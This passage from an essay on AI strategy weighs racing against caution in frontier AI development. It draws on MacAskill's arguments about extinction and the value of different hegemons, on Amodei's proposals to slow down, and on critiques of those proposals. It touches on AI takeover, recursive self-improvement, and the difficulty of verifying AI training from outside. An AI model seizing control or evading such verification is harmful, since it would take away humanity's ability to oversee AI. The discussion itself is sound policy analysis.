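### If someone else would take our place

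People sometimes decline to estimate *v* on the grounds that nobody can know which hegemon would be better over billions of years. They usually make an exception for extinction, since preventing it seems to decide whether there will be any civilisation. In an essay for Forethought on path-dependence, MacAskill argues that this exception is less simple than it looks.

If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years that Earth has left. If that chance is 50%, and aliens have a 50% chance of settling our part of the universe, as he estimates, then our part of the universe has a one-in-four chance of staying empty. Someone who expects those civilisations to be as good as ours should therefore think that preventing extinction is worth about 75% less than it first appears.

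In the worked example, this would make failure worth 0.75 instead of 0, and A should race if *v* were below about 0.93. But it would be odd to assume that intelligent raccoons and unknown aliens would do as well as humans, and then insist that one group of humans would do much worse than another. Someone who treats all civilisations as equally good should set *v* to 1, which makes caution slightly better than racing (0.95 against 0.94).

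An AI takeover is different because the AI's own civilisation would probably leave nothing for raccoons or aliens to settle. MacAskill therefore argues that anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad for the long run is already comparing civilisations, and so can't dismiss the choice of hegemon as unknowable.

This is a good argument against refusing to compare hegemons, but it gives little indication of how much they differ. One could consistently think that a Chinese-led future would be worth 99% as much as an American-led one, and an AI-led future 1% as much. Someone could also oppose a takeover because it might kill everyone alive today, without having any opinion about the next billion years.

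MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, which gives a rough idea of what is at stake. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread around their average. In effect, he thinks that knowing how this century turns out would explain about a third of the variation in value between possible long-run futures. Who controls superintelligence accounts for only part of that third. How people divide up space and what kinds of beings they design also contribute.

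But even a small share of the variance could matter. In the toy model that multiplies five factors, the average future is worth about 0.031, with a standard deviation of 0.056. Suppose the choice between two equally likely hegemons explained just 1% of the variance. The average future would be worth about 0.037 under one and 0.026 under the other, making *v* about 0.70, again almost on the dividing line. Nobody has shown that the true share is 1%, though. If it were 0.1%, *v* would be about 0.89, and caution would clearly be the better choice.

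### Slowing down without losing the lead

A country would not have to choose between racing and caution if it could slow down and keep its lead, which is roughly what Amodei hopes to achieve. If caution left A with a 75% chance of leading, as in the last row of the table of changes, caution would beat racing for every positive value of *v*.

His September plan has three steps. First, each leading company would let independent evaluators work inside it with much the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He thinks "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s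 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he doesn't want a slowdown to let China take the lead, so he supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment and stronger protection against the theft of models.

In November Amodei proposed a legal waiting period before a company could use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, but that Anthropic has begun with 14. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

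Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who offers to slow down to 85 when he ought to stop. Häggström supposes that AI might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level. With a 14-day wait for each, the total delay would be 84 days, far short of the year or two that Amodei wants. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, but even that may overstate the delay, because older models could keep doing research during each wait.

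Amodei has called the six-week delay "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), because American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is 12–23% of that lead. But when a single company waits, it mainly falls behind its American rivals, and the country's lead hardly changes. If every American company delayed for a year, the whole lead would be gone unless China slowed down too. Alexander estimates a lead of one to two years, which would allow a longer delay.

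Much might therefore depend on export controls, which could make China less willing to cooperate. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which two rivals each decide whether to pause. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and whether they think the prize exists. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up, which is the danger Amodei has in mind. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. On this view, showing Beijing detailed evidence of what went wrong at Hugging Face could improve safety more than another round of sanctions. But a laggard with too few chips might be unable to catch up, however hard it tried.

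The third step of Amodei's plan contains four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he models on the arms control talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its own successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering ordinary questions. Inspectors inside might be able to tell the difference, which is a reason to try embedded evaluators at home first. According to thezvi, the companies have not yet given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Rival governments would probably be even more reluctant to give inspectors access.

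The first official reactions were discouraging. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry criticised Amodei's September essay within two days. Amodei had asked China to cooperate while asking Washington to deny it chips. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump also opposed slowing down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". In the Leuven model, the more each side thinks the winner will gain, the fewer deals are worth keeping, so statements like Trump's make agreement harder.

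Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get to superintelligence first. In response, thezvi asks whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. In the worked example, if both sides slowed down together, A might keep its 80% chance of leading and also have the 80% chance of keeping control, which is better than racing for every positive value of *v*. Anyone who still opposed the pause must have another reason, such as deaths from diseases that AI could have cured sooner, and choosing better controllers would not answer that objection.
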